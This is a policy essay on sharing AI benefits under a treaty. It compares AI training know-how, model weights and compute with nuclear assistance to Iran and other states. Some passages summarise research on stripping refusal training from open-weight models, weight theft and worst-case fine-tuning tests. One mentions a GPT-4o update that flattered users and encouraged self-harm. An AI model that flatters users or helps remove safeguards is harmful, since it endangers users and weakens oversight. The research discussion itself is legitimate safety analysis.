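On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. Davenport (2025) reports in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* that early intelligence assessments suggested the strikes might have delayed it by only months.

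The damage to buildings was severe. The IAEA lists seven affected facilities that had held nuclear material, all part of the fuel cycle, including the plants at Natanz and Fordow and the Chinese-designed conversion plant. Iranian officials said the damage had stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Thirteen declared facilities were unaffected, including the Tehran reactor, the small Chinese reactors at Isfahan and the Bushehr power station, so most of the hardware that foreign governments had openly supplied was still standing.

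It is much less clear what happened to the uranium. Before the strikes, Iran stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and satellite images later showed regular traffic at the entrance. The IAEA cannot say how much uranium survived or where it is. It also has no current count of Iran's centrifuges, because in February 2021 Iran stopped giving inspectors access to the workshops that make them.

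These two gaps are more worrying together. Taking the whole 60% stockpile to 90% would need only about 1,300 units of work, compared with about 57,000 to make the same amount from natural uranium, so a plant far smaller than Natanz could do it. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the attacks began, and inspectors have never seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying in November that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

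Bombing worked better against programmes that depended on a single building. Fuhrmann points out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility for Israel to destroy, while Iran had several. Knowledge is even more widely spread than facilities. Israel also targeted nuclear scientists, in strikes that PBS's *Strike on Iran* investigated, and some of those killed would have been hard to replace. But Iran had been building and running centrifuges for about two decades, so many technicians must have learned parts of the work. Safeguards reports account for uranium to a tenth of a kilogram but don't measure expertise, so outsiders can only guess how much of it remains.

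Between the June war and February 2026, Iran let inspectors back into each of the undamaged facilities at least once, except for a power station under construction, according to PBS. It did not let them into the bombed facilities. In September 2025, the UN Security Council's earlier resolutions against Iran came back into force, requiring it to suspend enrichment.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped its inspections and has since returned only to Bushehr, in June and September. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran says talks on inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens further attacks.

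Diplomacy has not settled what will happen to the stockpile. Under a draft agreement described in Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), Iran would have at least diluted its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver. Dilution would have undone much of the separative work without moving the material abroad. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, with 23 of its 35 members voting in favor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026).

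By November large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but there was no peace settlement. Iran's security chief said that not "a single atom" of enriched uranium would leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reported that the stockpile and access for inspectors were still the main obstacles to a nuclear deal that month.

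### Would Iran have got there without the early help?

Former US officials disagree about how much American help contributed to Iran's nuclear capability. Robert Einhorn, a former arms control official, said in a June 2025 article carried by Deccan Herald, "We gave Iran its starter kit." Gary Samore, who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama on nuclear matters, says in a 2025 India TV report that "Iran's enrichment program is not the result of US assistance," because the centrifuge technology came from Pakistan.

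Scholars are similarly divided. Fuhrmann (2012) argues in *Atomic Assistance* that peaceful nuclear aid has made the world less secure, while Kemp's work on centrifuges implies that Iran could eventually have built them without foreign technology.

Samore is right about the machines, since no American, Chinese or Russian civilian project gave Iran a working centrifuge. The programme took nineteen years even with Khan's drawings, and would probably have taken much longer without them. Einhorn's description fits the people and institutions better, because a country with no nuclear scientists would have struggled to judge Khan's offer or use what he sold.

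How much time the early help saved depends on what would have replaced it. If the United States alone had refused, the Shah could have used oil money to buy from West Germany or France, which were both keen to sell, and the delay might have been very short. If every supplier had refused, Iran would have had to build its expertise more or less alone. The Tehran reactor's slow start suggests that this could have taken about ten years, though engineers could have done some of the learning while struggling with the first centrifuges. A delay of two to ten years seems plausible, but this is a guess based on one country's history.

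Even a ten-year delay might not have changed when Iran approached weapons-grade enrichment. Iran could probably have enriched to 60% soon after it reached 20% in 2010, but it waited until 2021, when the 2015 deal was falling apart. By then, its leaders' decisions were limiting the programme more than any shortage of skill or equipment.

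## Trained people as carriers of capability

The hardest thing to limit in a benefit-sharing clause may be the kind of experience that Iran's technicians kept after the bombing. A supplier can meter computing time or stop sending fuel, but nobody can take back what an engineer learned during a year in a foreign laboratory.

Much of this experience is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by doing the work and that written instructions do not fully convey. Evidence from nuclear programmes suggests that tacit knowledge is important but not indispensable. A training programme may therefore add meaningfully to what a government could learn from published papers, but a country may still be able to build a nuclear weapon without help from people who have already built one.

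### What weapons designers could not write down

The physicists who planned Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, expected a fairly small job. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, because the engineering was much harder than the physicists had assumed.

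The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for a 1995 study, also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The designers told them that a new colleague with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers. One of them had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Younger designers learned mostly by working alongside senior ones.

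The designers had an interest in stressing their own importance, since some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing. They also worked on sophisticated weapons, in which small errors matter more than in a crude bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge both points, so they also looked at how long other countries took to develop nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but nobody on its team had worked on the American project. It tested a copy in 1949, four years after receiving the documents. The original project had taken slightly less time. The leader of the Soviet design team recalled that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Part of the delay came from the need to build an industry to produce the explosive material.

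Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it took five years to build an atomic bomb, from 1947 to 1952. France took about as long without such scientists, and China took about nine years. Experienced people were therefore not essential, and having them did not guarantee speed. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Michael Dennis similarly expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but he does not expect it to stop.

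### Khan's job in the Netherlands

Before he became a smuggler, A. Q. Khan was an ordinary employee. From 1972 he worked as a metallurgist for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Because he knew German, he was asked to translate documents about an advanced centrifuge, a task well outside his own job. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. By his own account, his team first enriched a small amount of uranium in 1978.

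Iran took nineteen years to get from its first purchase to a full chain of machines, which looks slow next to Pakistan's programme. The comparison is rough, because the two milestones differ and Pakistan's government gave Khan plenty of money at a time when export controls were weaker. But Khan had also seen a working centrifuge programme from the inside, so he knew which parts mattered and which companies made them.

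Some of the knowledge the Iranian engineers lacked was simple. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, recounts that many of their centrifuges broke apart because technicians had assembled them with bare hands. Traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a machine spinning at more than 60,000 revolutions per minute. Finding the cause probably took the engineers weeks, but anyone who had worked in a centrifuge plant could have told them to wear gloves.

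### Programmes that failed despite trained staff

According to Carrigan, countries that built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent some of their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. By contrast, the exodus of unemployed Soviet weapons scientists that Western governments feared in the 1990s never happened.

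If this pattern holds generally, the usual route to a bomb looks more like an international fellowship than like hiring foreign experts. However, Carrigan starts with the programmes that made progress. Many other countries also sent scientists abroad, and most never tried to build a weapon, so the pattern is weak evidence of how risky a typical fellowship is.

Yugoslavia is a counterexample. It received generous civilian nuclear help, and after India's 1974 test its leader, Josip Broz Tito, ordered his generals to build a bomb, but they never did. A review by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2013) mentions poor organisation and the departure of scientists to the West. Jacques Hymans, in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that such help can hold back a weapons programme because it gives scientists more independence and makes it easier for them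 to emigrate.

Hymans later applied a related argument to other countries. According to his figures, as summarised in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), all seven countries that tried to get the bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in an average of seven years. Since 1970 only three of ten had succeeded, in an average of seventeen years, although nuclear knowledge had become much more widespread. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans blames this on rulers who interfered with their scientists and damaged the scientists' professionalism.

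Among the reviewers in the roundtable, Matthew Fuhrmann wanted more attention to other explanations, and Gaurav Kampani was not convinced that bad political leadership caused the failures. Export controls and inspections also became stricter over the same period. Still, training is probably most dangerous where a government can keep its experts and let them work without interference. A supplier cannot easily tell in advance which governments those are. The US Comptroller General's *Difficulties in Determining if Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* concluded that the contribution of American training "cannot be accurately estimated", because there was no way to establish what the trainees or their countries intended.

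### What people learn from large training runs

To make a frontier AI model, developers run thousands of chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's weights to predict text. They then improve the model with further training, including reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards good answers. Published papers explain these steps in outline, but the people who carry them out learn a good deal more:

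- They learn to select data, including which text to discard and how much computer code or mathematics to include. A mixture that works for a small model may work less well for a large one.
- They learn to set up reinforcement learning, which means choosing tasks of the right difficulty and writing rewards that the model cannot earn by cheating.
- They learn to diagnose failures. If the model suddenly gets worse halfway through training, the cause could be bad data, a software error or a faulty chip.
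- They learn cluster engineering, which is the work of keeping thousands of chips running together. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips.
- They learn which ideas do not work. Companies seldom publish their failures, so a newcomer may spend months and a lot of compute repeating them.

Some of this knowledge can be stated in one sentence. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. The knowledge that an idea failed can be just as brief, like the advice about gloves. An engineer can pass it on in a short conversation, even though it may have cost millions of dollars to discover.

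Other ideas take a full paper to explain but still spread easily. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Google researchers published it in 2017, and anyone could use it. The skill of diagnosing a failing training run spreads less easily, because an engineer must have seen many failures to learn it, and only a few organisations have clusters large enough to produce them.

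### How fast ideas and skills spread

OpenAI's o1 model shows how quickly an idea can spread. The company released a preview in September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, but kept the details secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, along with its weights and a paper describing the method and two approaches that had failed. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model on a simple number game.

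DeepSeek, though, already had a strong model to build on, experienced staff and thousands of chips. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would make the case a weaker test of independent replication. The new idea took roughly four months to reach a team that already had the skills, and that figure can't be used to estimate how long a country without such a team would need.

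Skills can also move quickly when skilled people change jobs. In April 2023 three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris. Five months later the company released a model that outperformed a Meta model nearly twice its size on many tests. Money and chips helped too, but a new company could hardly have worked so fast if its staff had been relying on papers to learn how to train models.

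The law offers limited protection against trained people taking what they know elsewhere. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Prosecutors could trace those files, but if an engineer remembers that a certain method failed, there may be no record, and a court would struggle to separate the employer's secret from the engineer's general experience.

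### How many people have the skills

Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research their draft treaty would restrict. They base this on rough estimates of several groups:

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |
| People attending the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
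| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |

David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a very large compute budget. That figure is mostly opinion. Author lists are firmer evidence of team size. The paper on DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, has 199 authors, and the paper on Kimi K2, another Chinese model, has 168.

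A fellowship scheme that trained forty people a year would produce about two hundred in five years. They would not be enough to create another DeepSeek, because a team also needs leaders with good judgement, and some fellows would take jobs elsewhere. But a team needs so few people that a fairly ordinary scheme could make a real difference to a country that has chips and money and lacks experienced staff.

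### Fellowships, secondments and shared laboratories

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban teaching restricted research, but it would not stop a foreign engineer from joining a permitted project, such as building a model for medical images, and learning to manage data and keep a cluster running. These skills are much the same whatever the model is for.

The draft would also let states train general models with up to 10²⁴ computing operations if officials approved and monitored the larger runs. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount. An engineer who spent two years on the largest permitted runs would therefore gain experience fairly close to what R1 required, although the draft would restrict those runs to approved methods.

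AI methods normally change so quickly that an engineer who leaves a leading company is out of date within a year or two. If governments agreed by treaty to stop research on better training methods, a former fellow's knowledge would become outdated much more slowly.

Fellowships and secondments differ in how much the visitor sees. A fellow on a university course learns mainly what the teachers choose to teach. An engineer on secondment to an AI company sits with its staff, reads internal messages and hears which experiments failed. Participants in jointly staffed laboratories learn even more, because they are there to solve problems with people from other countries and the exchange continues for years.

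Bucknall and colleagues note that Microsoft founded a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and that its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later started 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper models, and researchers around the world adopted them. The laboratory helped build Chinese expertise, but Microsoft and others elsewhere also benefited from its research.

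Shared work also lets each side observe the other. Bucknall and colleagues think that a rival using shared infrastructure would find it harder to make important progress unnoticed. Staff in a joint laboratory would probably know who the best engineers were and might notice if several of them suddenly left for unexplained government jobs. A similar argument holds that foreign-supplied power stations made weapons programmes easier to detect. However, the two sides can observe each other this way only while the laboratory remains open.

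Recipient governments will also want their fellows to come home, since a scheme that helps the best engineers to emigrate does little for development. A clause could require them to return, or offer to pay them if they do. But foreign training was useful to weapons programmes because trainees returned home, so this condition would increase both the benefit and the risk.

### Teaching people to use AI without teaching them to build it

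One compromise is to teach people to use and evaluate AI systems without teaching them to train them. This distinction works well for ordinary use. A hospital administrator who learns to check a model's summaries of patient records is no closer to being able to run a large cluster, and neither is a programmer who builds a farming app on somebody else's model.

Evaluation is harder to separate from development. Testing whether a model gives false or biased answers in Swahili reveals little sensitive information. But evaluators testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack need to draw out its best performance, and the techniques for doing so also make the model more capable in use. Bucknall and colleagues add that a good test of a dangerous ability gives developers who want a model with that ability a score to aim for.

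They consider it safer to train people in shared safety protocols and in methods of verifying what a developer claims about a system. This training would suit a treaty that needs inspectors from many countries. But an inspector must know what a real training run looks like to recognise a disguised one, and inspectors would also see much of other people's equipment.

The distinction is weakest for fine-tuning, in which developers adapt an existing model with a smaller amount of further training. Many recipient countries will want this most, because it lets them improve how well a model handles local languages or local law. It also teaches people several of the skills on the list, such as choosing data, designing rewards and working out why training went wrong. They would still lack experience with large clusters, and that experience is probably the best place to draw the line.

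### Limits on what trainees take home

Host organisations could divide work into compartments so that a visitor sees only one part. This can protect specific secrets, such as the recipe for a company's training data. But engineers often solve problems by talking to people in other teams, so strict compartments would slow the work and make the placement less useful to the visitor. Compartments also fail if people make exceptions, as happened when Khan got the centrifuge documents because someone needed a translator.

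Secondees are easier to manage in restricted roles. They could work on applications and safety tests without access to the training code or to meetings about failed experiments. The United States already requires a licence before an organisation shares certain controlled technologies with a foreign national, even inside the country. Such a rule suits things officials can list, such as chip designs and software, better than the general experience a person might pick up.

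Post-employment terms are probably the weakest protection. Companies in many places can use noncompete agreements to delay an employee's move to a competitor, but California, where several leading AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most of them. A treaty could require former fellows to report their jobs for some years, but their own government would have to enforce the rule, and it may be the one trying to hire them.

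Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. They also point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful work. Paying people well to do something else may work better than forbidding them to use what they know, but the payments would have to continue for as long as the knowledge remained dangerous.

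Carrigan's more modest proposal for nuclear training is that governments should tell the IAEA who is going where to train and what they are working on. An AI agency could keep a similar register of its own fellows quite cheaply. The register would not limit what anyone learned, but it could show that a country had moved most of its returning engineers into one secret project.

### If AI systems supply the experience

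Skills do not always stay scarce. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only in laboratories with an unusually skilled technician. Manufacturers later built much of the skill into machines that people could learn to use with ordinary training.

AI systems may be doing the same for AI development. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem capable of substantially speeding up the creation of superintelligence, but that judgement is now out of date. In 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of their research. A government with access to such systems may need fewer people who have spent years watching training runs fail, because the AI can read the error logs and test possible fixes. Training that country's engineers would then add less risk.

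If an AI agent can suggest a thousand experiments in an afternoon, compute becomes the main limit, because running them takes chips. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites earlier work describing compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Know-how is none of these. Negotiators could therefore be fairly generous with training if they were strict about chips.

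This reply depends on how much compute a dangerous system requires. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could get the same result after three years with one twenty-seventh of the compute. Kembery suggests that AI systems able to improve algorithms could make the requirement fall even faster, so a limit on chips that looked safe at first might not stay safe.

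Automation could also make the remaining experts more valuable. If AI agents do the routine work, ten people with good judgement might manage a project that once needed two hundred, and a handful of returning fellows would matter more. It is hard to say whether this effect would outweigh the falling demand for experience. A country that relied on hosted access for the missing skills would at least still depend on its provider.

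## Handing over model weights

A government that holds a model's weights does not depend on a provider. Weights are the result of training, so the recipient gets what the developer's engineers, data and chips produced and does not have to repeat the work. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

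The recipient can run and alter the model with nobody watching, and can copy it for almost nothing. The largest models take up terabytes, but a one-terabyte file fits on a portable drive, and a fast 10-gigabit connection can send it in about 13 minutes. The recipient still needs chips to run the model, and the number of chips limits how much work the model can do at once. Access to weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make the model, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

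A reactor ties its owner to the supplier much more closely than model weights do. It needs fresh fuel, which the supplier can withhold, and inspectors can count the fuel that goes in and comes out. Other governments are also fairly likely to notice when reactors, fuel or centrifuges cross a border, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb*. Weights need no refuelling, and inspectors would learn little by counting them, because copying weights leaves the original unchanged.

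Nuclear suppliers can sell a power reactor without selling an enrichment plant. AI has no separate peaceful mode, as Klyman and Piliero argue, so a general-purpose model's useful and dangerous abilities come in the same weights. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes advanced chips as a reward for states that accept inspection, and chips are at least physical objects that inspectors can count.

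### Why nobody can take weights back

Developers sometimes discover a problem only after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but it could not reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

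Patches have the same weakness, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A treaty could require recipients to update, and inspectors could confirm that the new version was running, but they could not confirm that nobody had kept a copy of the old one.

The supplier also has no usage record it can trust. The provider of a hosted model can see that a customer has spent three weeks asking about pathogens. With transferred weights, the only logs are those the recipient chooses to keep, so the supplier might never learn of a breach of the agreement. If it did, it could withhold newer models, which is a real penalty while AI is improving quickly. But under a treaty that halted progress, there would be few newer models to withhold.

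Model weights have already spread further than their developers intended. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to selected researchers, and somebody posted it online within about a week. In early 2024 Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Citing both incidents, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both companies had shared the weights with a limited group of outsiders, which is roughly what a confidential transfer under a treaty would do.

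### The security a recipient would need

A confidential transfer of model weights to one government is safer than a public release, as long as the weights don't leak. Negotiators can choose the recipient, and terrorists and states outside the treaty get nothing. But if a thief posts the weights online, the effect is the same as a public release.

RAND defines five security levels for weights according to the attackers that each level should usually stop.

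| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
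| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A recipient would need security at least as strong as the supplier's, because a thief can target the least protected copy. A model with a dangerous capability should probably be held at SL4 or higher, since rival intelligence agencies would want it. Few recipients could reach that level soon, as even the leading developers have struggled. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met SL3. A 2026 newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, but also describes a reported breach in April in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

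Each additional copy of a model's weights raises the risk of theft. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year. A developer with the only copy would have about a 10% chance of losing it within five years. If the developer shared the model with twenty governments, the chance of a theft from at least one of the 21 holders over the same period would be about 88%. The 2% is invented, and real thefts would not be independent, but a clause promising weights to every party would multiply the risk in roughly this way.

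Strict security also conflicts with the reasons for wanting weights. A government that wants to study a model closely or retrain it for local languages needs fairly free access to the file, which the higher security levels prevent. If it accepts the restrictions, it gets something close to hosted access on its own premises, though no foreign company can switch it off.

Good security also does not prevent misuse by the recipient, and it would help a government planning cyberattacks with the model keep that work secret.

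### Refusing to help and being unable to help

Handing over only models with strong safeguards may not be enough, because recipients could undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Researchers have repeatedly removed safeguards from downloadable models at little cost, in one 2023 case for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models in this way. A pilot test described in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no safeguards left on such models.

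Safeguards are fragile because a model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still contain the information. It learned the biology early in training and learned to refuse later, and someone with the weights can remove the refusals while leaving the knowledge intact. If the model never learned the biology, the recipient has to find the material and train the model on it, which can be slow and expensive. So only a model that lacks the dangerous ability stays reasonably safe once somebody else has the weights.

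Some researchers have tried to make safeguards survive retraining, with poor results so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred training steps, each a small update to the weights. They tested one of the best, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. Even harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it. A health ministry that adapted such a model to its own language might therefore remove the protection by accident.

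Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any safeguard. If they are right, tamper-resistant training can only make removing safeguards more laborious. That may be worth doing against a lone criminal, but it is much less reassuring when the recipient is a state with its own AI engineers.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge of hazardous biology out of models by filtering their training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on all the data. For the others, software searched the data for terms linked to hazardous biology. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, or about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used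 a second program in the final phase to restore flagged documents that it judged harmless. This two-stage filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models on biology related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. When the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

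The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This was more than ten times as much retraining as the earlier defences could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training material. The set of documents and questions they used cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. But a government receiving weights under a treaty could ask its own biologists to write the material, so this difficulty would hinder it less than other recipients.

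A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody supplies along with a question, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with such a tool could read the information without the model, which limits how much the model helps. Still, none of the defences they tested withstood every attack. Their models were also small and fairly weak. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether a much stronger model could work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

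Filtering training data seems to work for removing precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, such as laboratory methods for handling a virus, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. The ability to carry out cyberattacks is harder to remove because finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. The ability to develop more powerful AI is probably harder still to remove, since it draws on ordinary programming and mathematics, and few governments would want a model that was bad at both.

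### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers can also try to find out before release how dangerous an attacker might make a model, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They retrained the model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

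Retraining substantially improved the model in biology. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by a single point. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than an open-weight model from DeepSeek. Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. Every model scored zero on simulated attacks against computer networks unless the testers gave it hints.

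OpenAI's threshold for concern is "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the retrained model did not reach that threshold in either field. It adds that another open-weight model already did about as well on most of the biology tests. OpenAI therefore judged the marginal risk small and released the weights.

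The test also produced less encouraging evidence about filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half when training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar one trained without this cut. This may still be consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, in which the stricter filter removed nearly everything that looked hazardous. A model trained on half of the documents on a subject may still learn most of what they have in common.

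The result for gpt-oss was reassuring mainly because the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous, and that reason weakens as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put leading open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones, so by late 2026 the best open-weight models have almost certainly overtaken o3. The 2026 edition still found misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

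Wallace and colleagues also warn about judging each release only by what it adds. A series of models, each slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. Treaty officials who approved transfers one at a time could make the same mistake. Test results can also become outdated while the weights are still in use, since better tools and training methods may later make the same model more capable.

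### Weights with conditions attached

The safest weights to share today are those of narrow models, such as models that forecast the weather or detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. These models lack most of the knowledge that a weapons programme or a hacker would want. A recipient could retrain one, but would usually do better to start from a general model that anyone can download. Some narrow models could still be dangerous, such as one that designs viruses for gene therapy, so officials would have to look at what each model does.

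Older general models are also available now. After a year or two of public use, the supplier knows much more about what a model can do. If similar models are free to download, handing over the weights adds little risk but also brings the recipient little benefit.

A more ambitious idea is to send encrypted weights that run only on approved hardware. The technology, called confidential computing, keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of a chip, and the chip releases them only to approved software. Klyman and Piliero describe a nuclear precedent, the permissive action link, which is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a weapon. The United States shared this lock technology with the Soviet Union.

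Experts interviewed by RAND overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as an important next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for this use. Chip-makers now sell processors with the basic feature, but they designed it mainly to protect a customer's data from a cloud company, which is easier than protecting a model from a government that owns the building. RAND lists breaking into protected hardware as one way to steal weights. A government could take machines apart in its own laboratories for years, and it would need to succeed only once. Inspectors and tamper-evident seals might reveal the attempt, but perhaps not before someone had copied the weights.

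Expiring licences exist today only as legal promises. A contract can require the recipient to delete the model after two years, but the model will keep working if the recipient ignores the contract. Enforcing the expiry would require hardware that stops running the model unless the supplier sends a new key every month or so. As long as the hardware lock held, this would restore the kind of leverage that a fuel supplier has over a reactor operator. But the recipient would then be almost as dependent on the supplier as a customer with hosted access, and the supplier would take on the added risk that someone breaks the lock.

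## Sharing computing power for approved uses only

Computing power is easier to take back than model weights, since chips stay in a building and a cloud provider can close a customer's account in minutes. A benefit-sharing clause could therefore provide computing power for approved uses only, such as running a hospital's diagnostic software. But this works only if somebody can check what the chips are being used for, and most methods for checking this are unfinished.

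### Who holds the chips and who can switch them off

Governments could share compute by delivering chips, setting up an international pool, or paying for time on a cloud company's machines. Dennis and colleagues discuss all three options, which differ mainly in how much control the recipient gets.

A country that receives chips has physical control of them. The supplier can refuse to sell spare parts or newer models, which hurts more as the chips age, but it cannot reliably turn off today's chips remotely if the owner resists. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow remote switch-off once the technology exists, with the United States and China deciding jointly when to use it.

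The usual model for a pool is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. The pool's managers would grant computing time according to agreed criteria, such as where the users are and whether the work would help poorer countries. Normally they could also stop a job, but the host country's government could take over the building. A takeover would add little danger if the country already had many chips, but it would give a country with few chips a large cluster.

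With cloud credits, the provider keeps the chips and can reduce or end access at any time. Some cloud services rent out bare machines, on which experts can run almost any software. Others offer prepared tools for building applications, which give customers less freedom and presumably make it easier for the provider to judge what they are doing.

Cloud credits are riskier than hosted access to a finished model, because the customer can use them to train its own model. The provider has to notice unapproved training while the job is still running, because closing the account won't recover weights the customer has already downloaded.

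| Form of sharing | Who has the chips | Who can stop the work | What the recipient keeps if it is cut off |
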